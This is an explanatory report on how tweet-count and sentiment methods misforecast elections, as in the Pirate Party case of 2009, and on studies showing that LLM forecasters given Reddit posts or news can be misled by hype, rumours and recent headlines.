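# Why online discourse misleads election forecasts, and whether language-model forecasters inherit the problem

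## How online text is turned into a forecast

An election forecast estimates, before the votes are counted, who will win or what share of the vote each side will get. For most of a century, forecasters have relied mainly on opinion polls, in which interviewers ask a sample of people how they plan to vote. Around 2010, researchers began to use social media posts, which cost much less to collect and which people write without being asked. More recently, they have also put election questions to large language models (LLMs), programs that learn to predict text, mostly from the web, and that developers then train further to follow instructions. Both methods turn online writing into a forecast, but they do so differently, so a fault in one may or may not affect the other.

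### From posts to a vote share

A social-media election model computes a number from posts, such as how often people mention each candidate, and uses it to predict the vote. Any number computed from online posts to predict something outside the platform is a discourse signal. Gayo-Avello (2012), in *A meta-analysis of state-of-the-art electoral prediction from Twitter data*, divided the early models into four parts: how researchers collect posts, clean them, infer votes from them, and compare the inferred votes with the election result.

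Researchers start by collecting posts that contain chosen keywords. O'Connor, Balasubramanyan and colleagues (2010), in *From Tweets to Polls*, had a billion Twitter messages from 2008 and 2009, and for the US presidential race they kept those containing "obama" or "mccain". Keyword lists have since grown. *Quantifying Political Partisanship for Cross-Platform Analyses* (2026) collected Bluesky posts about the 2024 US election using candidates' names and slogans such as "ultramaga", "voteblue2024" and "letsgobrandon". A slogan tends to bring in posts from its own side, and posts that use none of the listed words never enter the data.

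The researcher also has to choose dates. In the studies Gayo-Avello reviewed, collection periods ranged from one week to three years. The choice matters because political posting comes in bursts. *Political Narratives in the 2024 Moldovan Presidential Election* (2026) covers 52,696 posts from X, Facebook and Reddit, written between 1 August and 25 October 2024, and 34.7% of them came from the three days around the vote on 20 October. A count ending two days before that vote would use a very different set of posts from one ending the day after.

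Ideally, the researcher then cleans the data by keeping only posts from eligible voters, removing spam, propaganda and automated accounts, and correcting for differences between the platform's users and the electorate. Most early researchers did little of this. Gayo-Avello found no study that removed spam or propaganda, and only two that tried to correct for who was posting.

Researchers have mostly used one of two methods to forecast votes from posts. The volume method takes a party's share of all mentions as its predicted share of the vote. Tumasjan, Sprenger and colleagues introduced it in *Predicting Elections with Twitter* (2010), using the German election of 2009. Some researchers count likes instead of mentions, according to *Predicting the 2020 US Presidential Election with Twitter* (2021). The sentiment method first sorts posts into positive and negative. O'Connor and colleagues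 did this with a list of about 1,600 positive and 1,200 negative words, counting a message as positive if it contained any positive word. The list marked the noun "will" as mildly positive, so thousands of messages containing the verb "will" also counted as positive.

O'Connor and colleagues argued that such errors cancel out over a large number of messages. That holds only if the errors affect the candidates evenly, as they acknowledged in a footnote. Gayo-Avello tested this condition on Twitter users who had publicly declared their vote in 2008. A similar word-list classifier was right 88.8% of the time when it assigned someone to Barack Obama, but 17.7% of the time when it assigned someone to John McCain. Collecting more messages does not cancel out errors this uneven.

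A real case shows the arithmetic. Gayo-Avello, Metaxas and Mustafaraj (2011), in *Limits of Electoral Predictions using Twitter*, applied both methods to the special Senate election in Massachusetts in January 2010, between the Democrat Martha Coakley and the Republican Scott Brown. In the six days before the vote they counted 52,116 tweets that named Coakley and 44,654 that named Brown, leaving out tweets that named both. The volume method divides 52,116 by the total of 96,770 and gives Coakley 53.9%. Brown won. For the sentiment method they used this formula, where pos and neg are the numbers of positive and negative tweets about a candidate:

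share of A = (pos(A) + neg(B)) / (pos(A) + neg(A) + pos(B) + neg(B))

The formula therefore counts an attack on one candidate as support for the other and ignores neutral tweets. It gave Brown 53.5%, which was close to the result. Adding tweets from election day and the ten hours after it flipped the volume count to 53.3% for Brown, because by then people were posting about his win.

The final comparison usually uses the mean absolute error, which is the average number of percentage points by which a forecast misses each party's or candidate's share. With minor candidates left out, Brown beat Coakley by 52.4% to 47.6%. The volume method missed each share by 6.3 points, so its mean absolute error was 6.3. Over six Senate races in 2010, the volume method had an average error of 17.1 points and the sentiment method 7.6, while professional polls typically miss by 2 or 3. The size of the error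 does not determine whether a method picks the right winner. The volume method picked the winner in Kentucky with an error of 39.6 points, and the sentiment method picked the loser in California with an error of 6.3.

All of the studies in Gayo-Avello's review appeared after the elections they covered. They were backtests, which score a method on questions whose answers are already known. A backtest can be sound, but a researcher who knows the result while choosing keywords and dates can unintentionally pick the ones that happen to work.

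### From a question to a probability

An LLM forecaster takes a question about a future event and returns a probability. Online text reaches it through training and retrieval. During training, the model processes a vast body of writing that includes news articles, social media posts and opinion pieces (*Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?*, 2026). Some developers then train it on forecasting itself by having it answer questions with known outcomes and giving it a higher reward the closer its probabilities come to what happened. The training text stops at a cutoff date, so for later events most systems retrieve documents at the time of the forecast and add them to the model's input.

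*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) describes a system that shows the whole sequence from online text to forecast. It starts from a prompt containing the question, some background, the resolution criteria (the rules for deciding whether the answer is yes or no), the resolution date and a cutoff date. The model may not use information from after the cutoff. If the question comes from a prediction market, where people trade contracts on future events, the prompt also includes the current market estimate.

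The model then works in a loop of at most ten steps. At each step it chooses one action, such as searching the web, reading pages it has found, opening a specific web address, or submitting a final answer. It also rewrites its notes, which Murphy calls a belief state. The notes contain a probability, a level of confidence, the evidence for and against, and any open questions. The instructions require a source for every piece of evidence.

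Online text passes through several filters before it reaches the forecaster. In a backtest, the search engine returns only pages dated before the cutoff. Because websites often update old pages, a smaller model also reads the results and discards any that describe later events. Otherwise the forecaster might read the answer, a problem known as temporal leakage. The main model then sees short extracts and selects pages for a full reading. The smaller model summarizes those pages, under instructions to extract facts, figures, dates and the views of named experts, and to "distinguish hard facts from speculation or editorial opinion".

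Murphy runs the process five times for each question and averages the answers, because different searches turn up different evidence. One question was whether the reference site WorldAtlas would show the name "Gulf of America" before 1 July 2025, after President Trump had ordered the Gulf of Mexico renamed. In one run, the model's forecast started at 50% and fell to 5% after a first search, on the reasoning that attempts at renaming usually fail. The forecast rose to 65% after searches turned up the executive order and the news that Google Maps had changed its label. Several more searches were inconclusive. At the last step, the model took into account that WorldAtlas uses fixed map images, which someone has to redraw by hand, and submitted 28%. The other four runs missed this point, and the average of all five was 57%. WorldAtlas did not show the name in time.

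### Scoring a probability

A single forecast of 57% is hard to call right or wrong. Probability forecasts are usually judged by the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A 70% forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not, while a 50% forecast always scores 0.25. On the WorldAtlas question, the average forecast of 57% scores about 0.32, worse than a 50% forecast, while the run that ended at 28% scores about 0.08. Averaging still makes sense as a policy because, with a squared penalty, the averaged forecast can never score worse than the five runs do on average, although a single run may score better.

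The Brier score also rewards honesty. Suppose that the true chance of an event is q and the forecaster says p. The expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The forecaster can't change the term q(1 − q). The other term is smallest when p equals q, so on average a forecaster gains nothing by setting p above or below q.

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a forecaster says 70% on a hundred occasions, about seventy of the events should occur. If only fifty-five do, the forecaster is overconfident at that level. Good calibration alone does not make a forecaster useful. In Murphy's test set, only about 12% of the questions taken from forecasting platforms ended in yes, a figure called the base rate. A program that answered 12% every time would have been well calibrated without using any information about individual questions.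 Its Brier score would have been about 0.11, far better than the 0.25 earned by always answering 50%. Scores therefore mean little without the base rate.

Developers often try to correct the calibration of forecasts a model has already made. Murphy used a standard method called Platt scaling. It converts each probability p to log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), multiplies by one constant, adds another, and converts the result back to a probability. The constants come from questions that have already resolved. A multiplier below 1 pulls forecasts towards 50%, and a multiplier above 1 pushes them away from it. Murphy found no clear overall gain from the method with his strongest model.

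Mean absolute error is used to evaluate predicted vote shares, while the Brier score is used to evaluate predicted chances of winning, and the two kinds of prediction are easy to confuse. A social-media model that gives a candidate 53% of the vote has not given her a 53% chance of winning. Converting a share into a chance requires knowing how large the method's errors usually are. If they follow a bell curve around the forecast with a standard deviation of 2 points, a predicted share of 53% in a two-way race means about a 93% chance of winning. With a standard deviation of 10 points, the chance is about 62%.

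### What forecasters have to beat

Polls are the natural alternative to a social-media model. Pollsters call random telephone numbers, try to identify likely voters, and adjust the answers because some age groups turn out more than others. O'Connor and colleagues estimate that a telephone poll of a thousand people costs tens of thousands of dollars. Posts cost far less to gather, which explains much of the appeal of counting them.

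LLM forecasters are usually compared with prediction markets and with skilled people. On a prediction market, a contract might pay one dollar if a candidate wins and nothing if she loses. A price of 62 cents can be read as a probability of 62%, since anyone who thinks the chance is higher can expect to profit by buying, which pushes the price up. Superforecasters are people with a proven record of unusually accurate forecasts. ForecastBench, an ongoing test by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with both superforecasters and the general public, as the research group Epoch AI explains. Its questions concern events that have not happened yet, so no training text can contain the answers.

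None of these benchmarks is fully independent of what it measures. Traders read polls, so polls can influence market prices. Murphy gives his system the market estimate as a starting point, so a forecast that repeated it would match the market exactly but add no information.

### Text as a sample and text as a source

A forecast can use online text in two ways. One is to treat posts as a sample of opinion and count who says what. Yu and Kak (2012), in *A Survey of Prediction Using Social Media*, describe a platform's users as a sample of everyone involved in an event, and warn that nobody controls how the sampling happens. The other is to treat a text as a source of reported facts. Suppose ten thousand posts cheer for one candidate and a single post correctly quotes a poll that has her opponent four points ahead. A count of posts would favour the first candidate, but a forecaster looking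 for reported facts would learn more from the post quoting the poll than from all the others.

Online text used as a sample needs representative writers, though it matters little whether any one of them is well informed. If the text is used as a source, it has to be reliable, and it doesn't matter how typical the writer is. Copying also affects the two uses differently. If five hundred accounts repeat the same accurate poll figure, a careful reader learns nothing more from the last 499, but a program that counts mentions records 500.

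Social-media models use text almost entirely as a sample of public opinion, but an LLM forecaster can use it as a sample or as a source of facts. Murphy's system mostly treats text as a source, looking for facts and checking where each came from. Other researchers use the model as a stand-in for the public. *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (2026) gave LLMs the social and demographic profiles of Czech voters, had them choose a party for each, and scored the totals by mean absolute error against the election result. Such simulated voters are called synthetic respondents, and their accuracy depends on how well the training text represents the people in question. An LLM that forecasts from memory, without searching, is harder to classify because it has learned from both poll reports and partisan posts, and its probability doesn't show which of them shaped it.

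These methods are open to four faults. A forecaster may mistake attention for support, since people also post about candidates they dislike. The people who post may differ from the people who vote, and the resulting error, known as sampling bias, does not shrink as the sample grows. Bots (accounts run wholly or largely by software) and people who coordinate their accounts may inflate the count or plant false reports. Finally, the ground truth, which is the outcome or label against which researchers score a forecast, may differ from one study to the next. This report discusses each fault first in social-media models, where researchers have studied it longest, and then in LLM forecasters.

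## Counting mentions: attention mistaken for support

The volume method's best-known success came in the German federal election of 27 September 2009. Other researchers soon showed that this success depended on which parties and days the count included.

### The German election of 2009

Tumasjan and colleagues collected 104,003 tweets, posted between 13 August and 19 September 2009, that named one of the six parties in the German parliament or one of their prominent politicians. About 70,000 of them named a party. A tweet that named two parties counted once for each, which gave 102,666 mentions. In a longer version of the paper, *Election forecasts with Twitter* (2010), they compared each party's share of mentions with its share of the vote, recalculated as if only these six parties had stood.

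| Party | Share of mentions (%) | Share of vote (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CDU (Christian Democrats, led by Angela Merkel) | 30.1 | 29.0 |
| SPD (Social Democrats) | 26.6 | 24.5 |
| FDP (Liberals) | 17.3 | 15.5 |
| Die Linke (the Left) | 12.4 | 12.7 |
| Greens | 8.0 | 11.4 |
| CSU (the CDU's Bavarian sister party) | 5.6 | 6.9 |

Both columns put the parties in the same order, and the mean absolute error is 1.65 points. Polls from six German institutes missed by 1.1 to 1.7 points, so a simple count of tweets did about as well as the worst of them.

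Tumasjan and colleagues did not claim that Twitter users resembled voters. In their data, 4% of the users wrote more than 40% of the messages. They also knew of earlier counts that had failed, including one on a Canadian political message board, where a party that later won an absolute majority got only 27.2% of the mentions. They explained the German result by comparing Twitter to a market for information, in which people follow accounts that prove reliable and forward messages they find valuable, so good information spreads further than bad.

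The legal scholar Cass Sunstein had objected that bloggers, unlike traders, have no financial reason to be accurate. Tumasjan and colleagues answered that play-money prediction markets forecast about as well as real-money ones, so reputation may be enough of an incentive. But play-money traders lose standing when they back the wrong party, whereas Twitter users lose nothing by forwarding a joke about a party, even though the joke adds to that party's count.

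Some of the paper's own figures show how this happens. It identified 82 accounts with the SPD's name in the account name, and about a quarter of their messages mentioned the rival CDU. Those messages contained negative emotion words more than twice as often as the messages about the SPD, but the volume method counts every one of them as support for the CDU. One of the paper's sample tweets predicted that the SPD would soon dissolve, and it counted towards the SPD's 26.6%.

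### The Pirate Party

Jungherr, Jürgens and Schoen (2011), in *Why the Pirate Party Won the German Election of 2009*, repeated the exercise with tweets they had collected themselves. They had more data, with 178,825 mentions of the same six parties over the same dates, and at first they got an even lower mean absolute error of 1.51 points. Then they added the Pirate Party, which campaigned mainly on internet policy and had a large online following. It received 34.8% of all mentions, far ahead of the CDU's 18.6%, so the method predicted that it would come first. It won 2.1% of the vote, and including it raised the mean absolute error to more than 9 points.

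Jungherr and colleagues anticipated the defense that leaving out the Pirate Party was reasonable because nobody expected it to enter parliament. They asked what that expectation was based on. It probably came from opinion polls, and a method that needs polls to choose its parties is not independent of them.

They also complained that Tumasjan and colleagues gave no rule for choosing parties. This is slightly too harsh, because the original paper describes the six as the parties represented in parliament, and a forecaster could apply that rule before any election without looking at a poll. But under that rule every new party gets a forecast of zero, however fast its support is growing. The rule also leaves unexplained why tweets should measure support for six parties and fail so badly on the seventh.

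Jungherr and colleagues also criticized the choice of dates. Tumasjan and colleagues stopped collecting tweets on 19 September, eight days before the vote, and did not explain why. When Jungherr and colleagues extended the count to election day, still leaving out the Pirates, the error rose from 1.51 to 2.13 points. They then kept 19 September as the end date and moved the start later, a week at a time. The error rose to 1.62, 1.82, 1.90 and 2.17, and reached 3.34 when only the last three days remained. Forecasters usually prefer the most recent polls, but in this test the most recent tweets gave the worst forecast.

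The criticism about the Pirate Party is more serious than the one about the time window, because adding the party changes the predicted winner. Changing the window gives errors between 1.5 and 3.3 points, which are all fairly small and, as Gayo-Avello noted, in the same range as the original result. These errors are enough to undo the claim that tweets come close to polls, but they do not show that tweets are useless.

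Tumasjan and colleagues replied in *Where There is a Sea There are Pirates* (2012) that the evidence supported their original conclusions. By Gayo-Avello's account, they also said that Twitter data should complement polls, not replace them, and that the prediction method was not their main contribution. He found the reply unconvincing, pointing out in *I Wanted to Predict Elections with Twitter* (2012) that the original paper's title contains the phrase "predicting elections with Twitter".

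He also thought they had toned down their claims. That is only partly fair, because they had already written in 2010 that Twitter "may complement" traditional forecasting. Calling Twitter a complement does not solve the problem of the Pirate Party, though. A second source helps a forecaster when it can correct the first, but in 2009 a forecaster needed the polls to know that the tweets were wrong.

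### What a mention records

Simple arithmetic shows why the method worked for six parties and failed on the seventh. Let v be a party's share of the vote, and let m be the number of mentions it attracts for each vote it wins, whether from supporters, opponents or people who are merely curious. Then

share of mentions of A = v(A) × m(A) / (sum of v × m over all parties)

The share of mentions equals the share of the vote only if m, the number of mentions per vote, is the same for every party. Dividing each party's share of mentions by its share of the vote gives a relative value for m. In the seven-party count for 2009, this value was between 0.44 and 0.84 for all six established parties, including about 0.65 for the CDU and 0.61 for the SPD. For the Pirate Party it was about 16.6, roughly 25 times the CDU's figure. The volume method therefore works when the parties counted happen to attract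 similar numbers of mentions per vote, and nothing in the tweets shows whether they do.

Gayo-Avello also tested how well the volume method identified the choices of Twitter users who had declared their vote in 2008, using counts of their earlier tweets. Random guesses made in proportion to the declared votes did slightly better than the counts for Obama voters and much better for McCain voters. Counting fails in this way whenever people talk about the candidate they oppose, because a McCain voter who spent the autumn complaining about Obama looks like an Obama voter.

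A mention also differs from an answer to a poll. A pollster asks everyone the same question, which is to choose between the parties. People on Twitter post when something prompts them, such as a television debate, a news story or another user's post, and a scandal can prompt as many posts as a success.

### Attention and support in the 2013 campaign

Jungherr, Schoen and colleagues (2016), in *Digital Trace Data in the Study of Public Opinion*, tested whether tweets followed support or attention during the 2013 German federal campaign. They bought tweets from 1 July to election day, 22 September, from a data vendor and kept those from accounts that used Twitter in German. This left 1,390,571 messages from 98,149 users. They counted mentions of the six parties from 2009, the Pirate Party, and the AfD, a party critical of the euro.

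Counting the parties' names gave a mean absolute error of 7.4 points, and counting their hashtags gave 9.7. Assuming each party would repeat its 2009 result would have given an error of only 3.6. The paper reports a much smaller error for the polls, 1.07 points, although the seven errors it lists average 1.37.

Counting mentions of candidates gave worse forecasts than counting mentions of parties. A forecast based on mentions of Merkel would have overestimated the CDU's vote share by about 40 points, because far more people tweeted about the chancellor than about anyone else in the race.

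Jungherr and colleagues found that counting only positive tweets, which might be expected to measure support rather than attention, produced larger errors than counting all mentions. The error was 13.1 points when they classified a sample of 6,479 tweets by hand, 14.8 points when they used a statistical method to estimate sentiment, and 16.8 points when they counted hashtags with which German users marked approval or disapproval, such as "#cdu+" and "#cdu-".

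Hashtag counts overstated support for the AfD and the Pirate Party, which together received about 78% of the approving hashtags but 6.9% of the vote. The AfD's 24,845 approving mentions came from 1,010 users, about 25 each. It also received 24,929 disapproving mentions, nearly twice as many as any other party, because people were arguing about it and its supporters were arguing back. A positive tweet may well express real support, but a count of tweets includes the same supporter each time they post.

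The Liberals attracted attention for a different reason. On 15 September 2013 they unexpectedly failed to win seats in the Bavarian state parliament. Mentions of the party jumped that day and stayed high for the last week of the federal campaign, while people speculated about whether it would fail to win seats nationally too. It did, with 4.8% of the vote, but its share of name mentions over the whole campaign was almost 17%, partly because people were discussing its collapse.

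Jungherr and colleagues also compared tweets with polls over time. Polls moved slowly, while mentions jumped from day to day. The variance of the Liberals' share of mentions was 15.6, against 0.36 for their poll results. The Greens' poll trend fell by about 4.5 points over the twelve weeks, while their share of mentions rose. If a rise in mentions had still meant a rise in support, a forecaster could have estimated any fixed bias towards certain parties at the start of the campaign and subtracted it.

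The researchers compared the two series on the same day and with either one lagging the other, and found no systematic relationship. The AfD came closest to the pattern the volume method relies on, since its poll numbers and mentions both rose, with a correlation of about 0.3 for hashtags.

Their evidence against reading tweets as support is stronger than their evidence that tweets measure attention. They matched peaks in the counts to events such as the leaders' debate on 1 September, but did not compare the counts with a separate measure of public attention, such as the amount of press coverage. They also acknowledged that the campaign was uneventful and the polls hardly moved. Because the polls changed so little, the weak correlations are weaker evidence than the large errors in the final shares.

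Jungherr and colleagues left open the possibility that tweets can forecast votes. In their view, attention and support can go together where the parties that dominate online also dominate at the polls. In Germany in 2013, the parties that dominated online did not dominate at the polls.

### Where mentions and votes go together

American House elections are better suited to counting mentions, since most are contests between a Democrat and a Republican. DiGrazia, McKelvey and colleagues studied them in *More Tweets, More Votes* (2013). According to *Sentiment of tweets and socio-economic characteristics as the determinants of voting behavior* (2020), a study of the 2019 Polish election, they combined the volume method of Tumasjan and colleagues with social and economic data on each district for the 2010 and 2012 elections.

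Their argument can survive much of the criticism so far. Jungherr and colleagues describe it as a claim that mentions show public attention, and that a large share of that attention indicates electoral success. On this view, strong candidates attract more discussion of every kind, including hostile tweets, so the count is informative even if no single tweet represents a vote.

The disagreement is then about how stable the link between mentions and votes is. A two-way race usually has no heavily mentioned minor party, like the Pirate Party, to distort the count, and a clear favourite is likely to get more mentions as well as more votes. The link is weakest when a scandal, a blunder or a surprise draws attention to the weaker candidate.

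An association across many districts is also a weaker result than an accurate forecast of any one of them. Tweets could track votes on average and still be far off in individual races, as they were in several 2010 Senate races.

It also matters how much tweets add to what forecasters already know. In a study that Gayo-Avello reviewed, Livne and colleagues predicted the winners of American races in 2010 from facts such as each candidate's party and incumbency, and were right 81.5% of the time. Adding the candidates' tweets raised the figure to 83.8%, and adding the network of connections between their accounts raised it to about 88%. Most of the accuracy therefore came from facts unrelated to Twitter. The study used the candidates' own accounts instead of the public's mentions, so it is only indirect evidence about the volume method.

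The volume method has had other successes. Tumasjan and colleagues cited a Japanese study in which the most-mentioned candidate won in more than 80% of constituencies, and a count for the 2010 British election that missed the national shares by 1.75 points on average. For the 2011 Dutch Senate election, Gayo-Avello calculated an error of only 0.89 points from published tweet counts. Across the six elections he compared, however, tweet counts were more accurate than repeating the previous result in three and less accurate in three.

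### The average over many studies

Skoric, Liu and Jaidka (2020) made the broadest comparison in *Electoral and Public Opinion Forecasts with Social Media Data*, a meta-analysis that combines the results of many separate studies. They divided the methods into those based on sentiment and those based on what they call structure, meaning counts and network measures such as mentions, likes and followers. They also separated sentiment methods that use word lists from those that use machine learning, in which a program learns from examples to classify posts.

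The table shows each method's average mean absolute error and average R², the share of the variation in the real results that the forecasts account for. Lower error and higher R² are better. The number of estimates behind each average is in parentheses.

| Method | Mean absolute error, in points | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment from word lists | 6.4 (30) | 0.69 (14) |
| Structure | 5.0 (103) | 0.62 (114) |
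| Word lists and structure | 4.8 (5) | 0.61 (22) |
| Sentiment from machine learning | 3.6 (74) | 0.41 (51) |
| Machine learning and structure | 2.1 (20) | 0.82 (4) |

Counting mentions therefore misses by about 5 points on average. In a two-way race, a 5-point error in each candidate's share changes the gap between them by 10 points. Machine learning reduces the error, and combining it with structure lowers the average to about 2 points, in the range of professional polls.

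That last figure warrants caution because it rests on 20 estimates and some machine-learning methods have learned from polls. Gayo-Avello cites a study of the 2011 Irish election in which the classifier was trained with polling data for the same election. Its error was 3.7 points, compared with 5.6 for a plain count of tweets, and some of the gain may have come from the polls.

Researchers are also more likely to publish a method that worked than one that failed, which Gayo-Avello called the "file drawer" effect. As a result, all of these averages probably overstate how well the methods work.

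The two columns also rank the methods differently. Machine learning clearly beats word lists on mean absolute error, but word lists have a much higher R² when each is used alone. This is partly because the averages come from different sets of estimates, so they do not compare the methods on the same elections. The two measures also capture different things. A forecast that exaggerated every party's distance from the average by the same factor would have a perfect R² and still get almost every share wrong. A researcher can therefore report a close fit between tweets and votes without having a usable forecast.

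The type of election made less difference than the German case might suggest. The average error was 4.8 points under proportional representation, where small parties tend to do better, and 4.3 points under other systems. Small parties could still cause larger errors. Gayo-Avello noted that all the researchers who had repeated the method of Tumasjan and colleagues left out minor parties, even in countries where the results were poor, so those studies don't show how badly the method would have done on a party like the Pirates.

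Most of these studies are backtests, but *140 Characters to Victory?* (2015) used tweets to forecast the British general election of May 2015 before the vote. It pointed to a hung parliament with Labour as the largest party, but the Conservatives won an outright majority. Most polls also missed the size of the Conservative lead, so the election was hard to forecast by other methods too.

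## When language-model forecasters read chatter and news

The volume method goes wrong because it counts mentions of a party regardless of why people mention it. An LLM forecaster reads the posts, so in principle it can recognize a joke or a complaint and give it no weight. Researchers test whether it does by giving a model the same questions with and without online text and comparing the scores.

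### Forecasting from Reddit

Ye, Dineen and colleagues (2026) ran this comparison in *HINDCAST* with text from Reddit, where users post in topical forums called subreddits. They built a frozen archive of 220,943 posts and 18,094,365 comments from 20 subreddits, dating from January 2024 to January 2026. Every model searches the same archive, and the search tool returns only posts and comments older than a set cutoff, which guards against temporal leakage.

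The questions came from Polymarket, a prediction market. Ye and colleagues began with 3,427 markets that had ended in yes or no and kept 216, of which 106 ended in yes. They set the cutoff at the day before each market closed, or at 31 January 2026, when the archive ends, for markets that closed later. Most did, and the median gap between cutoff and closing was 23 days.

Nine open models, which anyone can download and run, forecast each question in two ways. In the first, the model received only the question, the resolution criteria and the cutoff date. In the second, it could also search the archive for up to three rounds. It started with six queries, opened the 20 highest-ranked posts and their authors' recent history, listed the missing evidence, and searched again. It stopped early if its stated confidence reached 0.7. Finally, it weighed the evidence for yes against the evidence for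 no and gave a probability.

Retrieval lowered the Brier score for eight of the nine models. Qwen3-32B, the biggest model in the test, had the largest proportional gain, improving from 0.234 to 0.179. Without retrieval, five of the nine models did worse than 0.25, the score for always answering 50%, and with retrieval three did. Only a small version of DeepSeek-R1 got worse, going from 0.256 to 0.318. Ye and colleagues think its long chains of reasoning left too little room for the evidence.

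The benefit of retrieval depended heavily on the topic. For each topic, the researchers counted the forecasts that changed from wrong to right with retrieval, subtracted those that changed from right to wrong, and added up the results for eight of the models.

| Topic | Net forecasts corrected by retrieval |
|---|---|
| Sports | +16 |
| Awards | +12 |
| Trading and commodities | +7 |
| Crypto | −3 |
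| Technology and AI | −5 |
| Elections and politics | −7 |
| Social media and celebrities | −7 |
| Other | −10 |
| Entertainment | −31 |

The net loss of 7 questions on elections and politics is weak evidence of harm, since it is spread over eight models and comes to less than one question per model. The net loss on entertainment is larger, at about four questions per model. The counts also leave out Qwen3-32B, the model that gained most from reading.

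A forecast counts as correct here if it falls on the correct side of 50%, so the number of correct forecasts can fall even when the Brier score improves. With retrieval, Llama-3.1-8B lost 91 correct forecasts and gained 64, but its Brier score improved from 0.250 to 0.230 because its wrong forecasts were closer to 50%.

Ye and colleagues attribute the pattern to what people post. In the weeks before a match or an awards ceremony, Reddit users discuss injuries, form and earlier prizes in concrete detail. On the topics where retrieval made forecasts worse, the most prominent posts were often opinions with little connection to the outcome.

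### How fans' excitement displaced a base rate

Nearly all the entertainment questions asked whether a particular song would be number one on the Billboard Hot 100, the main US singles chart, in a particular week. The answer was nearly always no, because most songs never reach number one. Without retrieval, the models stayed near this base rate and were usually right. With retrieval, they searched music subreddits, found fans looking forward to the release, and recorded the enthusiasm as evidence for yes. Almost all the evidence therefore favored yes, and the procedure called for moving the forecast in proportion to that imbalance.

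Bayes' rule shows how far the forecast should have moved:

odds after reading = odds before reading × P(hype if the song reaches number one) / P(hype if it does not)

Suppose ten songs have a realistic chance of reaching number one in a given week, so each starts at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. Suppose also that fans post excitedly about 95% of the songs that reach number one and 80% of the contenders that do not. Excited posts are then only about 1.19 times as common for songs that succeed, so seeing them raises the probability from 10% to just under 12%. To justify a forecast of 50%, they would have to be nine times as common. If the song misses number one, a forecast of 10% gets a Brier score of 0.01, while a forecast of 60% gets 0.36, and lower scores are better.

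Mentions of the Pirate Party made the volume method inaccurate for a similar reason. People would have talked about the party online whether or not it was going to win votes, just as fans talk about a new single whether or not it will top the chart.

Ye and colleagues suggest that this problem grows the longer a market stays open, because more chatter builds up. On long-lived markets, retrieval spoiled 144 forecasts and corrected 106, while on medium-length ones it spoiled 329 and corrected 381. Another of their tests, which reran two of the models with the cutoff at 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of each market's life, gives this idea little support. Qwen3-8B's Brier score with retrieval stayed between 0.215 and 0.224, although the later cutoffs let it read far more discussion. The test did not separate out long-lived markets, so it does not rule out the explanation.

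### Rumours and headlines

News articles can mislead a forecaster in the same way as forum posts, though they are usually more careful. Karkar and Chopra (2026), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, collected about 10,000 questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites, covering January to July 2025. They removed trivial ones, such as daily coin flips, and sampled 150, with 25 in each of six categories. GPT-5, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered each question from memory, then again with up to ten news snippets published before the question was created.

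The table shows the percentage of correct answers, first averaged over the four models and then for GPT-5 alone.

| Category | Four models, no news | Four models, with news | GPT-5, no news | GPT-5, with news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 47 | 59 | 56 | 60 |
| Sports | 52 | 59 | 52 | 56 |
| Politics | 67 | 68 | 64 | 72 |
| Geopolitics | 85 | 80 | 84 | 84 |
| Technology | 68 | 58 | 68 | 68 |
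| Entertainment | 63 | 49 | 52 | 56 |

News helped most in finance and did most harm in entertainment, as Reddit posts did in Hindcast. But with 25 questions in each category, a single question moves one model's accuracy by four percentage points. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's drop from 68% to 56% in entertainment, for example, is a net change of three questions. All four models answered the same 25 questions, so averaging their results removes less of this noise than it would if each had answered different ones.

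GPT-5, the newest of the four, did not lose accuracy in any category, and its Brier score got worse only in entertainment. The overall decline comes from the three older models.

The Brier scores in this study are hard to interpret, so accuracy is the safer measure. Without news, GPT-4.1 was right on 88% of the geopolitics questions but had a Brier score of 0.40, far worse than the score from always predicting 50%. The prompt asked each model for an answer and a "confidence", and some models may have given their confidence in the answer "no" when the formula required the probability of "yes".

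Karkar and Chopra describe three mistakes that models made when they read the news. One is recency bias, or giving too much weight to the latest reports. A model had to predict whether the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, would be above 6,050 on 13 June. It correctly predicted no without news, but switched to yes after reading about "record highs" and analysts' higher targets.

They call the second mistake rumour overweighting. The model was asked whether US tariffs on China would be above 150% by the end of June 2025. Without news, it answered no with a confidence of 0.85, citing precedent and the obstacles to changing policy. With news, it answered yes with a confidence of 0.65, because headlines from late April and May described a rise to 150% as "likely" and the model treated this almost as a decision. The correct answer was no. A yes required the government to put a tariff above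 150% into effect before the deadline, so even a rise to exactly 150% would not have counted.

The third mistake, definition drift, happens when search results change how the model interprets the question. One question asked whether applications for MATS would open in March. Without news, the model correctly understood MATS as an academic program that usually opens applications in that month. With news, it answered no because the Mid-America Trucking Show dominated the search results and the model took MATS to mean the show.

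Karkar and Chopra give examples of these mistakes but do not measure how often each one occurs. The examples show how reading can turn a right answer into a wrong one, but the accuracy figures are a better guide to how much reading hurts forecasts overall.

### How the choice of questions affects the result

The way Ye and colleagues chose their questions probably makes retrieval look better than it is. A program searched the archive for posts about each market and scored how strongly they supported the outcome that happened. The researchers kept only markets with strong evidence. Questions on which Reddit users were confidently wrong were therefore less likely to enter the test.

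They also removed posts and comments with a voting score below 5, and posts with fewer than three comments. This removed a lot of noise, but votes measure popularity, so the filter may also have dropped dull corrections and kept popular speculation.

The balance between yes and no outcomes matters even more. Before the selection, 83% of the resolved markets had ended in no, but in the final set only 51% had. Reading articles tends to raise a small model's forecasts, which reduces accuracy only slightly when half the answers are yes but a lot when few are.

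In *The Corroboration Illusion*, Lu and Zhang (2026) tested forecasters that could search 17.4 million news articles on 500 questions, only 15% of which ended in yes. With retrieval, the Brier score of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, worsened from 0.159 to 0.250, and its average forecast rose from 33% to 49%. A second small model's score worsened from 0.192 to 0.226. Retrieval made both models slightly better at ranking likely events above unlikely ones, so the articles did contain useful information, but the general rise in the models' probabilities outweighed this gain. Forecasting 15% every time would have scored 0.127, better than either model with or without news.

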